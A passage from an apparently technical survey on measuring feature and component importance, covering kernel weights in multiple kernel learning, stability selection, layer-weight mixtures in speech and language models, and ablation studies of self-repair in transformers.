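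Their alternative, the feature importance ranking measure (FIRM), uses the model's output and ignores its weights. For each value $t$ that a feature $f$ can take, it averages the output $s$ over all inputs on which the feature has that value. The importance is the standard deviation of these averages:

$$q_f(t) = \mathbb{E}[\,s(X) \mid f(X) = t\,], \qquad Q_f = \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[\,q_f(f(X))\,]}$$

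Every exact model of the two copies outputs $x$, so FIRM gives the same result for all of them. The output is $t$ when the first feature equals $t$, and $t/2$ when the second does. The second feature varies twice as much, so both have an importance equal to the standard deviation of $x$, whatever the penalty or the units.

Zien and colleagues also tested FIRM on 5,000 random DNA sequences. They planted the motif GATTACA near position 35 in half of them and then replaced one of its letters at random, which left about a quarter of the motifs intact. The trained SVM's weight on the full motif was erratic, because shorter pieces of it stayed intact more often and were more useful for classification. FIRM correctly ranked the full motif as the most important feature between positions 20 and 50.

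The averages depend on how the inputs are distributed, which is usually unknown, and Zien and colleagues admit that calculating them is infeasible in general. They give formulas for special cases, such as normally distributed features, and suggest fitting a straight line in other cases.

A second drawback, if the aim is to explain a particular model, is that FIRM's scores can be unfaithful to it. A model with coefficients (1, 0) never uses the second copy, so setting that copy to zero changes nothing, but FIRM scores both copies equally. Zien and colleagues intended this, and count FIRM's ability to score features the model does not contain as a strength.

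### Weights that cancel noise

A feature can also get a large weight without containing any information about the target. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two measurement channels. The first records a brain signal plus a disturbance such as a heartbeat, $x_1 = s + d$, and the second records only the disturbance, $x_2 = d$. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. MKL with one kernel per channel would give each a weight of 0.5, since it uses only the lengths of the weight vectors. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that both channels contain the signal.

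In the second example, the best linear classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. The uninformative channel has a correlation of 0.04 with the class, compared with 0.83 for the informative channel and 0.92 for the two combined.

Both examples are built to make the effect large. If only half of the variance in $x_2$ came from the disturbance and the rest were unrelated noise, the best weight for $x_2$ would be half the size of the first channel's. But Haufe and colleagues point out that weights can be interpreted directly only when the channels are uncorrelated, which is rarely true of brain recordings.

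They propose replacing each weight with the covariance between the channel and the model's output. In both examples, this gives the uninformative channel a score of zero. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses this transformation to compare brain regions, for the same reason. FIRM is closely related. For a linear model with normally distributed inputs, it equals the same covariance divided by the channel's standard deviation.

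The original weights correctly show that the classifier uses the second channel, and its predictions would get worse without that channel. Haufe and colleagues have in mind a surgeon who needs to know where the signal is to decide which tissue to avoid. An engineer who wants to remove a sensor from a brain-computer interface needs to know what the classifier uses, so zero covariance is not a good reason to remove that channel.

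### Changing the penalty

A squared penalty removes the tie between equal copies by giving each a coefficient of 1/2, and small differences between near-copies no longer determine which one the model uses. However, irrelevant kernels usually keep small non-zero coefficients, so the fit doesn't produce a short list of kernels to report.

Kloft, Rückert and Bartlett (2010), in *A Unifying View of Multiple Kernel Learning*, place the sparse and squared penalties in one family, $(\sum_m \|w_m\|^r)^{2/r}$, with $r = 1$ for sparse MKL and $r = 2$ for the plain sum. As $r$ grows beyond 2, the penalty depends more and more on the longest part, which encourages the parts to have equal lengths. In the limit, the features $x$ and $2x$ get coefficients of 1/3 each.

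This extreme setting, approximated with $r = 64$, was the most accurate on both real problems. For detecting gene starts, its AUC was 87.7%, compared with 85.3% for the plain sum and 84.8% for sparse MKL. For detecting attacks in network traffic, the AUCs over the range with few false alarms were 99.7%, 99.3% and 99.4%, respectively. But sparse MKL again did best on artificial data with only one informative kernel, so no single $r$ suits every problem.

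The kernel weights under this family are unsafe to read as importance, because each weight is proportional to $\|w_m\|^{2-r}$. Above $r = 2$ the exponent is negative, so at $r = 4$ a kernel whose part $w_m$ is twice as long gets a quarter of the weight. The most accurate classifiers in these two experiments therefore gave smaller weights to the kernels with longer parts.

### Stability selection

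Meinshausen and Bühlmann keep the sparse penalty and use repeated fits to decide which selections to believe. Their method, stability selection, has much in common with the bootstrap test for kernel weights, but counts how often a feature is selected instead of how often its weight is above average:

1. Draw a random half of the data and run the selection method on it, over a range of penalty strengths.
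2. Repeat this about 100 times.
3. For each feature and each penalty strength, work out the share of runs that selected the feature.
4. Keep the features whose highest share reaches a threshold $\pi$, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

If there are $N$ candidate features and a run selects $q$ of them on average over the whole range of penalties, the expected number of false selections $V$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi - 1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{N}$$

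With 1,000 candidates, 28 selected per run and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is 784/800, or just under one false selection. It assumes that the selection method does at least as well as random guessing and that the irrelevant features are statistically interchangeable, which real data rarely satisfy. In tests on two real feature sets with simulated targets, the number of false selections still stayed close to the intended level. Shah and Samworth's *Variable selection with error control* (2011) changes the method to draw the halves in non-overlapping pairs, and *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) reports that their bounds need neither assumption.

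The gain in reliability can be large. Meinshausen and Bühlmann took measurements of 4,088 genes in 115 bacterial samples and scrambled all but six genes across the samples, so that only those six could be related to vitamin production. A lasso tuned by cross-validation selected 14 scrambled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes selected were all unscrambled. When they also varied each gene's penalty at random from run to run, all six unscrambled genes ranked ahead of every scrambled one. In the earlier example, random penalties also make the method select the irrelevant third feature much less often than the two relevant ones.

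With more features than samples, 100 runs on half the data take about as much computation as 25 full fits, or three times as much as ten-fold cross-validation. That is manageable for a lasso, but the method has more trouble with near-copies of a feature. As in the bootstrap test, two near-copies on the same scale can split the selections between them, so that both miss the threshold. If one copy is on twice the scale and the penalties are not randomised, every run selects it and none selects the other, so it gets a perfect score because of its units. As a partial solution, Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention counting how often a run selects at least one member of a set. The pair would then score 100%, but the analyst has to know in advance which features belong together.

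### What a model uses and what the data require

An "important" feature can be one that a particular fitted model uses, or one that any accurate model would need. For the features $x$ and $2x$, sparse MKL's weights of 0 and 1 are correct in the first sense, because setting the second feature to zero destroys the prediction and setting the first to zero changes nothing. But an accurate model needs only one of the two features, and either will do. A single fit can't show this because it is only one of many equally accurate solutions.

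FIRM has a similar limit, even though it doesn't use the weights. Zien and colleagues trained an SVM on a simple logical rule that it was not flexible enough to learn fully. FIRM's scores for the SVM's output differed from its scores for the true answers. They conclude that FIRM helps to understand "the learner, rather than the problem".

People who read kernel weights as importance usually want to learn about the problem itself, such as which brain regions contain information about a face. Someone who asks why a particular language model reported 491 instead of 492 is asking about one network with fixed parameters. A retrained network might work differently, but that matters only if someone extends the conclusion to other networks.

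The problem of units also mostly disappears if the scores measure changes in the output. Doubling a component's output and halving the weights applied to it changes neither the network's behaviour nor the effect of removing the component, but it would change a score based on the size of weights or activations.

Attributions can also fail for other reasons. A component may have a large effect because it cancels something another component added, so its score doesn't indicate what information it carries. Two components may do the same job, and even with the parameters fixed, there may be no single way to divide the credit between them. Researchers also have to choose whether to score layers, heads or single connections, much as Schrouff and colleagues had to choose an atlas.

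Circuit discovery can bring back the arbitrary choice between copies. Searching a fixed network for a small sufficient circuit is similar to using the lasso to select features. As in the toy network with parts A and B, different runs of the search may then return different circuits from the same network.

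## Networks with one learned weight per layer

A neural network has its own kernel, which splits exactly into one part per layer. This lets researchers apply multiple kernel learning to layers, and one group has built networks that do so.

### The kernel inside a network

When training adjusts a network to do better on one example, its output on other inputs changes too. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how strongly two inputs are linked in this way. For each input, take the gradient of the output $f$, which lists how much $f$ would change per small change in each parameter $\theta_p$. The NTK multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products:

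$$\kappa(x, z) = \sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(z)}{\partial \theta_p}$$

If the layers are infinitely wide and suitably scaled, this kernel stays fixed during training, and training the network is equivalent to kernel regression. Every parameter belongs to exactly one layer, so grouping the sum by layer gives

$$\kappa(x, z) = \sum_\ell \kappa^{(\ell)}(x, z)$$

In *Understanding Layer-wise Contributions in Deep Neural Networks through Spectral Analysis*, Dandi and Jacot (2021) use this split to calculate each layer's share of the reduction in training error. They prove that early layers contribute relatively more to learning patterns that vary quickly with the input.

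The split is exact, but it doesn't attribute a decision to layers. For example, in a two-layer network with one parameter per layer, $f(x) = b\,a\,x$, the first layer's kernel is $b^2xz$ and the second's is $a^2xz$. The first layer's share of the total is 90% when $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, but 10% when $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, although both networks compute $3x$. The shares describe how much each layer would change the output if training continued, which depends on how the factor of 3 is divided between $a$ and $b$.

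In this example the first layer's kernel depends only on the second layer's parameter. In *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, Lou, Mingard and colleagues (2022) show that in a deeper network each layer's kernel is the product of two factors, one set by the layers before it and the other mostly by the layers after it. They score each layer by how well its kernel's pattern of similarities matches the correct labels, ignoring the kernel's overall size. In a 10-layer network trained on MNIST handwritten digits, the middle layers scored highest.

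### A readout and a weight for every layer

All the layer kernels in this sum have a weight of 1. Alemohammad, Babaei and colleagues (2021), in *NFT-K*, built a network whose layers have learned weights instead. An ordinary network makes its prediction from the last layer's output. Theirs gives each layer $\ell$ its own readout, a linear map that turns the layer's output into a score $f_c^{(\ell)}$ for each class $c$. The final score is a weighted sum:

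$$f_c(x) = \sum_\ell \omega_{\ell c}\, f_c^{(\ell)}(x), \qquad \omega_{\ell c} \ge 0$$

Ten layers and ten digits give 100 weights, which are trained along with the rest of the network. Any weight that becomes negative during training is reset to zero.

For fixed weights and infinitely wide layers, training this network is again kernel regression, and the kernel is a weighted sum with one term per readout. Learning the weights as well is therefore multiple kernel learning. Each term is the complete NTK of the network up to that readout, not one of the layer parts $\kappa^{(\ell)}$ above, so the term for the fifth readout includes the parameters of all five layers.

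The theorem in *NFT-K* multiplies each kernel by $\omega_{\ell c}$, but the definition of the NTK gives the square. The gradient of the weighted sum is $\sum_\ell \omega_{\ell c} \nabla f_c^{(\ell)}$, and the kernel multiplies two such gradients:

$$\sum_\ell \sum_m \omega_{\ell c}\,\omega_{m c}\, \big\langle \nabla f_c^{(\ell)}(x), \nabla f_c^{(m)}(z) \big\rangle$$

The readouts start from independent random values centred on zero, so the terms with $\ell \ne m$ average out in a very wide network. The remaining terms each contain $\omega_{\ell c}^2$. This agrees with the case of a single readout, where doubling the weight doubles every gradient and quadruples the kernel. The printed formula is probably a slip. It doesn't affect which weights are zero or which is largest, but weights of 0.6 and 0.3 correspond to kernel weights in a ratio of 4 to 1.

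Alemohammad and colleagues compared their design with ordinary networks on MNIST and on film reviews, where the task is to tell positive from negative.

| Task | Layers | Ordinary network | With layer weights | Weights equal to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 96.89% | 97.25% | 53.0% |
| | 20 | 97.22% | 95.23% | 45.5% |
| Film reviews | 5 | 86.73% | 86.4% | 50% |
| | 10 | 86.31% | 86.7% | 45% |

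Three of the four networks were within half a point of the ordinary network's accuracy, but the 20-layer digit network lost two points. In the 10-layer digit network, only layer 1 had a non-zero weight for the digit 2, and Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that the later layers do not contribute to classifying 2s. They call layer 7 critical for telling 4s from 9s, because the two digits had similar weights except at that layer, which only 4 used. They describe layers 1 and 7 as crucial overall.

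### Do these readings hold up?

The reading for the digit 2 is correct only about the score for 2, which the network computes from layer 1 alone. The other readouts have no direct effect on that score. But the network answers "2" only when this score is higher than the other nine, and those use later layers. Damage to layer 7 could raise the score for 4 and turn a correct 2 into a 4.

A zero weight also doesn't mean that a layer is unnecessary, because each layer works on the output of the one before it. If layer 3 had a weight of zero for the digit 4, breaking it would still change what layer 7 receives and therefore the score for 4, so layer 3 could have a large total effect despite having no direct effect. In the film-review experiment, two layers had no weight for either class, which Alemohammad and colleagues take to show that a significant part of a network can go unused. The readouts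 from those two layers do go unused, but the layers themselves are dispensable only if no later layer has a weight above zero.

The sizes of the non-zero weights are even less informative, because each weight can be scaled up and its readout scaled down to compensate, without changing any output. Ordinary MKL limits this rescaling through its fixed budget and penalty, whereas here the weights only have to be non-negative. A penalty on large parameters could also determine how the scale is divided between weight and readout, but the one used for the digits had a coefficient of only 0.000002. Scaling each digit's weights to a common length, as Alemohammad and colleagues did for their heatmaps, doesn't help, because each layer can be rescaled separately.

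Rescaling cannot turn a zero weight into a positive one, so readings based on zeros are less vulnerable to this problem. But the zeros may come from random initialization. The initial parameters were drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. If the layer weights were drawn the same way, about half would have been negative, and the rule against negative weights would have set them to zero before training began. A readout whose weight is zero also stops learning from its errors, which makes it harder for the weight to become positive.

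The reported zeros look much like random ones, since all four shares are close to half. If each weight had an even chance of being zero, about one in eleven 10-layer digit networks would have a digit that relies on a single layer. Typically, one or two of five layers, or two or three of ten, would have no weight for either kind of film review. The similarity between 4 and 9 is harder to attribute to chance, because any particular pair of digits would differ in at most one of ten layers only about 1% of the time. But with 45 pairs, at least one would be that similar in over a third of networks.

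Training the same network from several random starts would show whether these patterns are real, but Alemohammad and colleagues report no repeated runs. Their experiments used layers of 128 or 256 units, and at that size the kernels change as the layers learn, so the equivalence with MKL is only approximate.

### Mixing the layers of a frozen model

Learned layer weights are more common in a simpler design, which leaves a trained model unchanged and learns only how to combine its layers. Peters and colleagues introduced it in 2018 with the language model ELMo. If $h_\ell$ is the output of layer $\ell$, a small predictor receives the mixture

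$$\tilde h = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell h_\ell, \qquad \alpha_\ell \ge 0, \quad \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell = 1$$

and training learns the weights $\alpha_\ell$ together with the predictor. All layers share one predictor, so a layer can't make up for a small weight with a larger readout of its own.

This mixture is the standard way to test models on SUPERB, a collection of 15 speech tasks. Yang, Chang and colleagues (2024) used it to compare 33 models in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* and found that it usually works better than the last layer alone. Using the mixture instead of the last layer reduced wav2vec 2.0 Base's error in recognising phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, from 28.4% to 5.7%.

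Researchers often interpret the weights as showing where a model stores information. *An Empirical Analysis of Speech Self-Supervised Learning at Multiple Resolutions* (2024) uses them to find the layers that matter for each task and cites several earlier papers that did the same.

In a transformer like GPT-2, this reading runs into the residual stream. The output of layer $\ell$ is the running sum $x_0 + u_1 + \dots + u_\ell$, where $u_k$ is what layer $k$ added. Substituting this into the mixture gives

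$$\tilde h = x_0 + \sum_k (\alpha_k + \alpha_{k+1} + \dots + \alpha_L)\, u_k$$

Layer 1's addition always enters the mixture at full strength, even if $\alpha_1$ is zero. With equal weights on 12 layers, the last layer's addition enters at one twelfth. The weight $\alpha_\ell$ therefore measures how much the mixture uses the stream at depth $\ell$, not how much it uses layer $\ell$'s addition. The formula is only a rough guide for models that rescale the stream after each layer, such as BERT.

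### Weights that make up for size

Layers also differ in the size of their activations, which distorts the weights much as a difference in units does in MKL. A layer with small activations needs a larger weight to contribute as much as the others.

This problem has led to at least one doubtful conclusion about a language model. Toshniwal and colleagues reported in 2020 that XLNet relies heavily on its input embeddings, the vectors it looks up before the first layer, to work out which phrases refer to the same thing. In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) found that the embeddings were far smaller than the outputs of later layers. They argue that the large weight on the embeddings compensates for their small size. When they tested each layer separately, the embeddings did poorly and the middle layers did best. XLNet did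 hold its linguistic information in earlier layers than BERT, so the weights were not entirely misleading.

Yang and colleagues found the same effect in the last layers of several large speech models. These layers have very small activations and extremely large weights, yet the last layer of wav2vec 2.0 contains little useful information. They recommend scaling every layer's output to a common size before learning the weights. This scaling did not affect performance on the tasks.

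When each layer has its own linear map before the mixing, a smaller weight can again be offset by a larger map. *What Do Self-Supervised Speech and Speaker Models Learn?* (2024) therefore multiplies each weight by the size of its map. This removes the arbitrary split between the two, but not differences in the size of the activations going into the map.

### The heaviest layer and the best layer

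Yang and colleagues found that even after they scaled the layers to a common size, a layer's weight was a poor indicator of how well it works alone. They trained a separate predictor on every other layer and compared its performance with the layer's weight in the mixture. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.71 for removing noise from speech, 0.49 for identifying speakers, 0.39 for recognising phonemes and 0.37 for recognising emotions. For identifying speakers, the layer with the largest weight was not the best layer in either of the two models they plotted.

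For voice conversion, which changes the speaker's voice but keeps the words, the correlation was −0.69, so the mixture tended to give more weight to layers that did worse on their own. Layers that carry information about the original speaker can let the original voice leak into the result. For every model tested, the best single layer beat the mixture on the main measure of quality.

In *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, Pasad (2025) found a higher average correlation, 0.66 over ten combinations of task and model. But a general measure of how much each layer's output reveals about the words spoken correlated with performance at 0.90, although it was not fitted to any of the tasks. On most tasks, the best single layer did at least as well as the mixture.

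A layer that performs badly alone can still be useful in a mixture, for instance by supplying something the others lack or by cancelling noise. A low correlation between the weights and how well each layer performs alone therefore doesn't prove that the weights misrepresent the layers' contributions to the mixture. But it does mean that the weights can't be used to rank layers by how much information about the task each one contains, as many researchers have done.

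The weights also depend on the training objective. In *Rethinking Speech Representation Aggregation in Speech Enhancement* (2026), a model trained to reconstruct clean sound put most of its weight on the features that enter the first layer, while the upper layers held the most information about phonemes. Detailed acoustic features help rebuild a waveform, so the weights may have been right for the task, but they would mislead anyone using them to find phoneme information.

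Sometimes the learned weights barely differ between layers. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) reports layer weights for 247 tasks about word forms, such as telling singular from plural. In no task was the largest weight more than 2.24 times the smallest. The 50 most uneven cases all favoured higher layers, contrary to the common view that models handle word forms in their lower layers. However, differences this small could easily reflect the size of the activations.

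The layer with the largest weight can perform very poorly on its own. Li, Chiang and Lee (2026), in *Improving Large Audio-Language Model Embedding Baselines for Instruction-Aware Speech Retrieval*, built a system that searches recordings according to a written instruction, such as "Same speaker" or "Find the answer", and chooses new layer weights for each instruction. After correction for activation size, layer 13 of the audio encoder had the largest weight for all five instructions tested. But a version trained on layer 13 alone placed 2.0% of the correct answers among its top 50 results, compared with 94.5% for the last layer alone and 90.5% for the full mixture. Li and colleagues say that the corrected weights describe relative sizes, not causal contributions.

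The changes in weights between instructions were more informative. "Find the answer" put less weight on layer 13 and more on the last layer than "Same speaker" did. The single-layer versions show why, since layer 13 was better at matching speakers and the last layer was better at finding answers. A layer's activations on a given recording are the same whatever the instruction, so comparing one layer's weight across tasks avoids much of the problem with activation size.

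Li and colleagues also trained a version with one fixed set of learned weights. This version found 58.3% of the relevant recordings on average, compared with 57.3% for a plain average of the layers and 62.9% when the weights were chosen to suit the instruction. The small gain from fixed weights resembles the comparison between sparse MKL and a plain sum of kernels, where learning the weights often gained little or nothing. *PRiSM* (2026), a set of speech tests, found that learned mixtures did better than the last layer on some tasks and worse on others, and no model improved on all of them.

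### Training the weights again

Few papers report whether repeating the training produces the same weights. In *Layer-Wise Decision Fusion for Fake Audio Detection Using XLS-R*, Xiao and Vu (2026) trained detectors for computer-generated speech from five random starts. With the usual mixture of 25 layer outputs, each run relied on a few layers, which differed between runs. The error rate on test data similar to the training data was much steadier, averaging 7.0% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The speech model stayed fixed throughout, so the differences in layers must come from how the detector was trained on top of it.

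Xiao and Vu then gave each layer its own classifier and learned weights for the 25 scores. Layers 4 to 8 and 18 to 21 received high weights more consistently, and the average error fell to 4.9%. On recordings from real-world sources, it fell from 11.0% to 7.5%. Xiao and Vu think the usual mixture makes the detector depend on too few layers. Their only evidence on the consistency of the weights is a visual comparison of heatmaps.

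Their second design resembles the one in *NFT-K*, which suggests that weights on separate readouts can be fairly stable. However, each of their scores measures how similar a recording is to a learned example of real speech, on a scale with fixed limits. A classifier therefore can't inflate its score to offset a small weight. Their weights also can't get stuck at zero, because the function that produces them always returns positive numbers.

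*From Spectrograms to Shallow Speech SSL* (Wen, Alam and Charton, 2026) reports a steadier result with only six layers, in a detector for faked videos. The average weights decreased from the first layer to the sixth in all three training runs, but the first layer's weight ranged from 0.27 to 0.43, so its exact share means little.

Wen and colleagues also made all six layer weights equal in one trained detector. Its AUC fell from 89.6% to 88.3%, so the detector depended on the uneven weights, but not heavily. Some of that loss may have occurred because the rest of the detector had learned to work with the original weights. Because all six weights changed at once, the test can't show whether the first layer deserved the largest one.

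## Ablation studies of attention heads and whole layers

Most ablation studies change one component at a time and recompute the output, unlike Wen and colleagues' test of layer weights. Researchers often compare the result with a score computed without intervention, and the two frequently conflict.

### Splitting a logit into terms

The score that needs no intervention is direct logit attribution, which relies on the final residual stream being a sum. For the prompt about Mary and John, it works as follows:

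1. Run the model once and save the vector that each component adds to the stream at the last position.
2. Save the scale σ, the number by which the final normalisation divides the stream.
3. Divide each vector by σ, multiply it entry by entry with the unembedding's vector for "Mary", and add up the products.

The results, together with one for the starting vector, add up to the logit for "Mary":

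$$\text{logit} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_c u \cdot c, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}$$

Here $c$ runs over the vectors in the sum, $x$ is the final stream with $d$ entries, and $u$ is the unembedding's vector, including some fixed factors from the normalisation. This formula is for RMSNorm, which is used in the model that *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied. GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts the average entry, but the sum still holds.

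The split is exact for the run in question, but σ depends on every component. Suppose one component adds (2, 0) and another adds (2, 3), so the stream is (4, 3), which has length 5. σ is proportional to the length, so let the logit be the first entry divided by the length. The logit is then 0.8, and each component gets a score of 0.4. Without the first component, the stream is (2, 3), its length is about 3.6, and the logit is about 0.55. Removing the component lowers the logit by only about 0.25, even though the other component's output hasn't changed.

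### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

A component's direct effect is the effect of changing it while holding everything else fixed, including σ. Its total effect also includes the effects of whatever else changes in response. Direct logit attribution measures the direct effect, and ablation normally measures the total effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two:

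$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head directly adds 3 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 1, self-repair is −1 − (−3) = 2. This value also depends on what replaces the head's output. If the replacement still adds 0.5, the head's direct effect changes by only −2.5, and the same drop in the logit gives a self-repair of 1.5.

The result can also be negative. If the logit falls by 5 when the head's own term was 3, later components contributed less to the logit without the head's output. The steering heads in GPT-2 small are an example.

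Two networks can have a self-repair of 2 for different reasons. In the first, the head adds 3 to the logit and a later component subtracts 2 in response. When the head is ablated, that component stops subtracting, and the logit falls from 1 to 0. In the second, the head also adds 3, but the later component does nothing until the head is ablated. It then adds 2, so the logit falls from 3 to 2. The logit falls by 1 in both networks, but only the second has a backup. Researchers distinguish the two cases by applying direct logit attribution to the later components before and after the ablation.

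### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind ablated every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model from the company's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of a whole attention or MLP layer with its output on each of 15 other prompts, then averaged the results.

The researchers expected ablating a layer to do at least as much damage as the layer's direct effect implies, because ablation also removes input that later layers use. On most prompts and in most layers, it did less damage than that, and outside the last layers the total effect of ablation was only weakly related to the direct effect. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect.

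Later layers partly repaired the effect of an ablation in two ways. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to add more to the logit of the right answer, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Several late MLP layers also normally lowered the logit of the most likely word, and they lowered it less after an ablation. Attention layers did more of the repair when the ablated layer was early, and MLP layers did nearly all of it when layer 23 of 32 was ablated. When a middle layer was ablated, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

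Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads in GPT-2 come from dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. DeepMind trained its model without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training updates occasionally break a component, which would favour networks that can cope with the loss.

### A million tokens of ordinary text

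To test more than factual prompts and remove less than a whole layer, Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training text. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. On average, the model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, and they found the same in other models.

Self-repair varied enormously around the averages. For the same head, it could be almost zero on one token and larger than the head's direct effect on another, so that ablating the head improved the prediction. For some heads, the direct effect on a token barely predicted the effect of ablation there. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

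Part of it comes from the final normalisation. Pythia's last-layer heads have no attention or MLP layers after them, because the two kinds of block in a Pythia layer run side by side, yet ablation still damaged the output less than expected. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so σ shrinks to a smaller value σ′ and everything left in the stream counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

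Even a tiny change in scale can offset much of a head's effect. If the logit is 15, the head adds 0.5 and the scale ratio is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so more than half of the head's effect seems to have been repaired. On the tokens where each head mattered most, this rescaling made up for around 30% of the head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough indication, partly because they had to limit each token's share to between 0 and 100% to get a usable average.

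Much of the rest came from a few neurons, the individual units in an MLP layer. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron often made up for 10% of a head's direct effect. Most of these neurons were of the first kind, which had opposed the head's effect and did so less once the head was removed. The neurons involved changed with the text. In one test on a smaller Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens.

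Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative account, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer corrects whatever error remains. If one head's contribution is missing, the error persists until a later head with a similar function removes it. They support this account with the finding that some heads contribute less when their own output is first added to their input. However, the loss of some basic heads, such as those that look up the previous token, did not seem to be repaired at all.

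### Repair inside the attention softmax

Repair can also happen within a single head. An attention head gives each position a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) give an example with three positions in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. The positions have weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values the head can copy from them are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Removing the first score shifts all the weight to the second position, which leaves the output at 1. Only removing both scores drops it to 0.

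This is the toy network with two sufficient parts again, and it also misleads methods that replace ablation with gradients. A gradient estimates the effect of a tiny change, and one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all components at once. If $s_j$ is the weight on position $j$ and $g_j$ is how strongly the output depends on that weight, then the gradient for the score $a_j$ is

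$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Positions with equal $g$ cancel out. With weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 in the example, the gradient for the first score is 0.49 × 0.02 × 1, or about 0.01. Earlier components that set these scores therefore look unimportant. Edin and colleagues looked for such cases among the most important 1% of attention weights in several language models and found them in every input, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

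GIM changes how the gradients are computed in three ways. It flattens the softmax weights, so that positions with different values enter the sum and the gradient doesn't vanish. It treats σ as fixed, which removes the repair that comes from rescaling. It also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. For instance, if the two quantities are 4 and 5 times the input, an input of 3 gives a product of 12 × 15 = 180. The ordinary gradient predicts that setting the input to zero will remove 360, twice the true amount.

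On a benchmark for finding circuits, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method with results for every task and model. On the benchmark's other measure, which ignores the signs of the attributions, the two methods performed about equally well.

The softmax correction may not be the main reason for the improvement. Edin and colleagues switched off each change in turn while scoring the words of yes-or-no questions. A measure of faithfulness, averaged over their five models, was 0.66 with or without the softmax correction, though a second measure got slightly worse without it. The first measure fell to 0.47 without the fixed σ and to 0.31 without the halving. GIM assumes that any change to the network disturbs all the competing scores together, which Edin and colleagues call naive. If a real change would affect only one score, the ordinary small gradient is correct.

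### Self-repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured self-repair in six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. In each model, they zeroed the strongest name-copying heads until their direct contribution to the right name's lead had fallen by about 0.8. They chose the heads on one set of sentences and measured the effect on 2,000 others.

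| Model size | Direct contribution removed | Fall in the lead | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

A negative fall means the lead grew. The three smallest models more than made up for the damage, so judging by ablation alone, their name-copying heads would seem to do nothing useful. In the three largest models, at least half of the damage reached the output.

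One reason is that smaller models suppress the right name more in normal operation. Like GPT-2 small, the Pythia models have heads that reduce the right name's lead, and these heads reduce it less when the copying heads are removed. They normally subtract about 1.1 logits in the 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model, so the larger model can recover less of the lead this way.

The 12B model still has backup heads. When Gupta and colleagues stopped the main ones from reacting, the lead fell by 0.88 instead of 0.58. But the net change over all the remaining heads was only 0.07, perhaps because other heads reacted in the opposite direction. The main backup response came from a single head in the 1B model and was spread over 34 heads in the 12B model.

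The OPT family showed a similar trend, but each size has only one training run, and the drop between 1.4B and 2.8B looks more like a step than a steady decline. The 32% for the 6.9B model is also far below the 70% in McGrath and colleagues' model of about the same size. The two studies differ in the task, the size of the ablated parts and what replaced them, so model size alone is a poor predictor of how much repair occurs.

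### What to put in a component's place

Setting an output to zero assumes that zero means "no information", an assumption that Wang and colleagues' noisy results call into question. Zeroing also tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda examined one Pythia head on the tokens where it mattered most. The LayerNorm scaling factor σ shrank on 100% of those tokens when the head's output was set to zero, 99% when it was replaced with its average, and 91% when it was replaced with an output from other text.

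Replacing an output with its average keeps whatever is constant in it, but the model may not handle the average like any other value. If a head outputs 1 on half of all prompts and −1 on the other half, its average of 0 may never occur. An output resampled from another prompt is realistic but can carry false information. A head that copies "Mary" might now copy "Susan", and the measured damage would include the effect of the wrong name. Results also vary with the prompt chosen for resampling, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 prompts.

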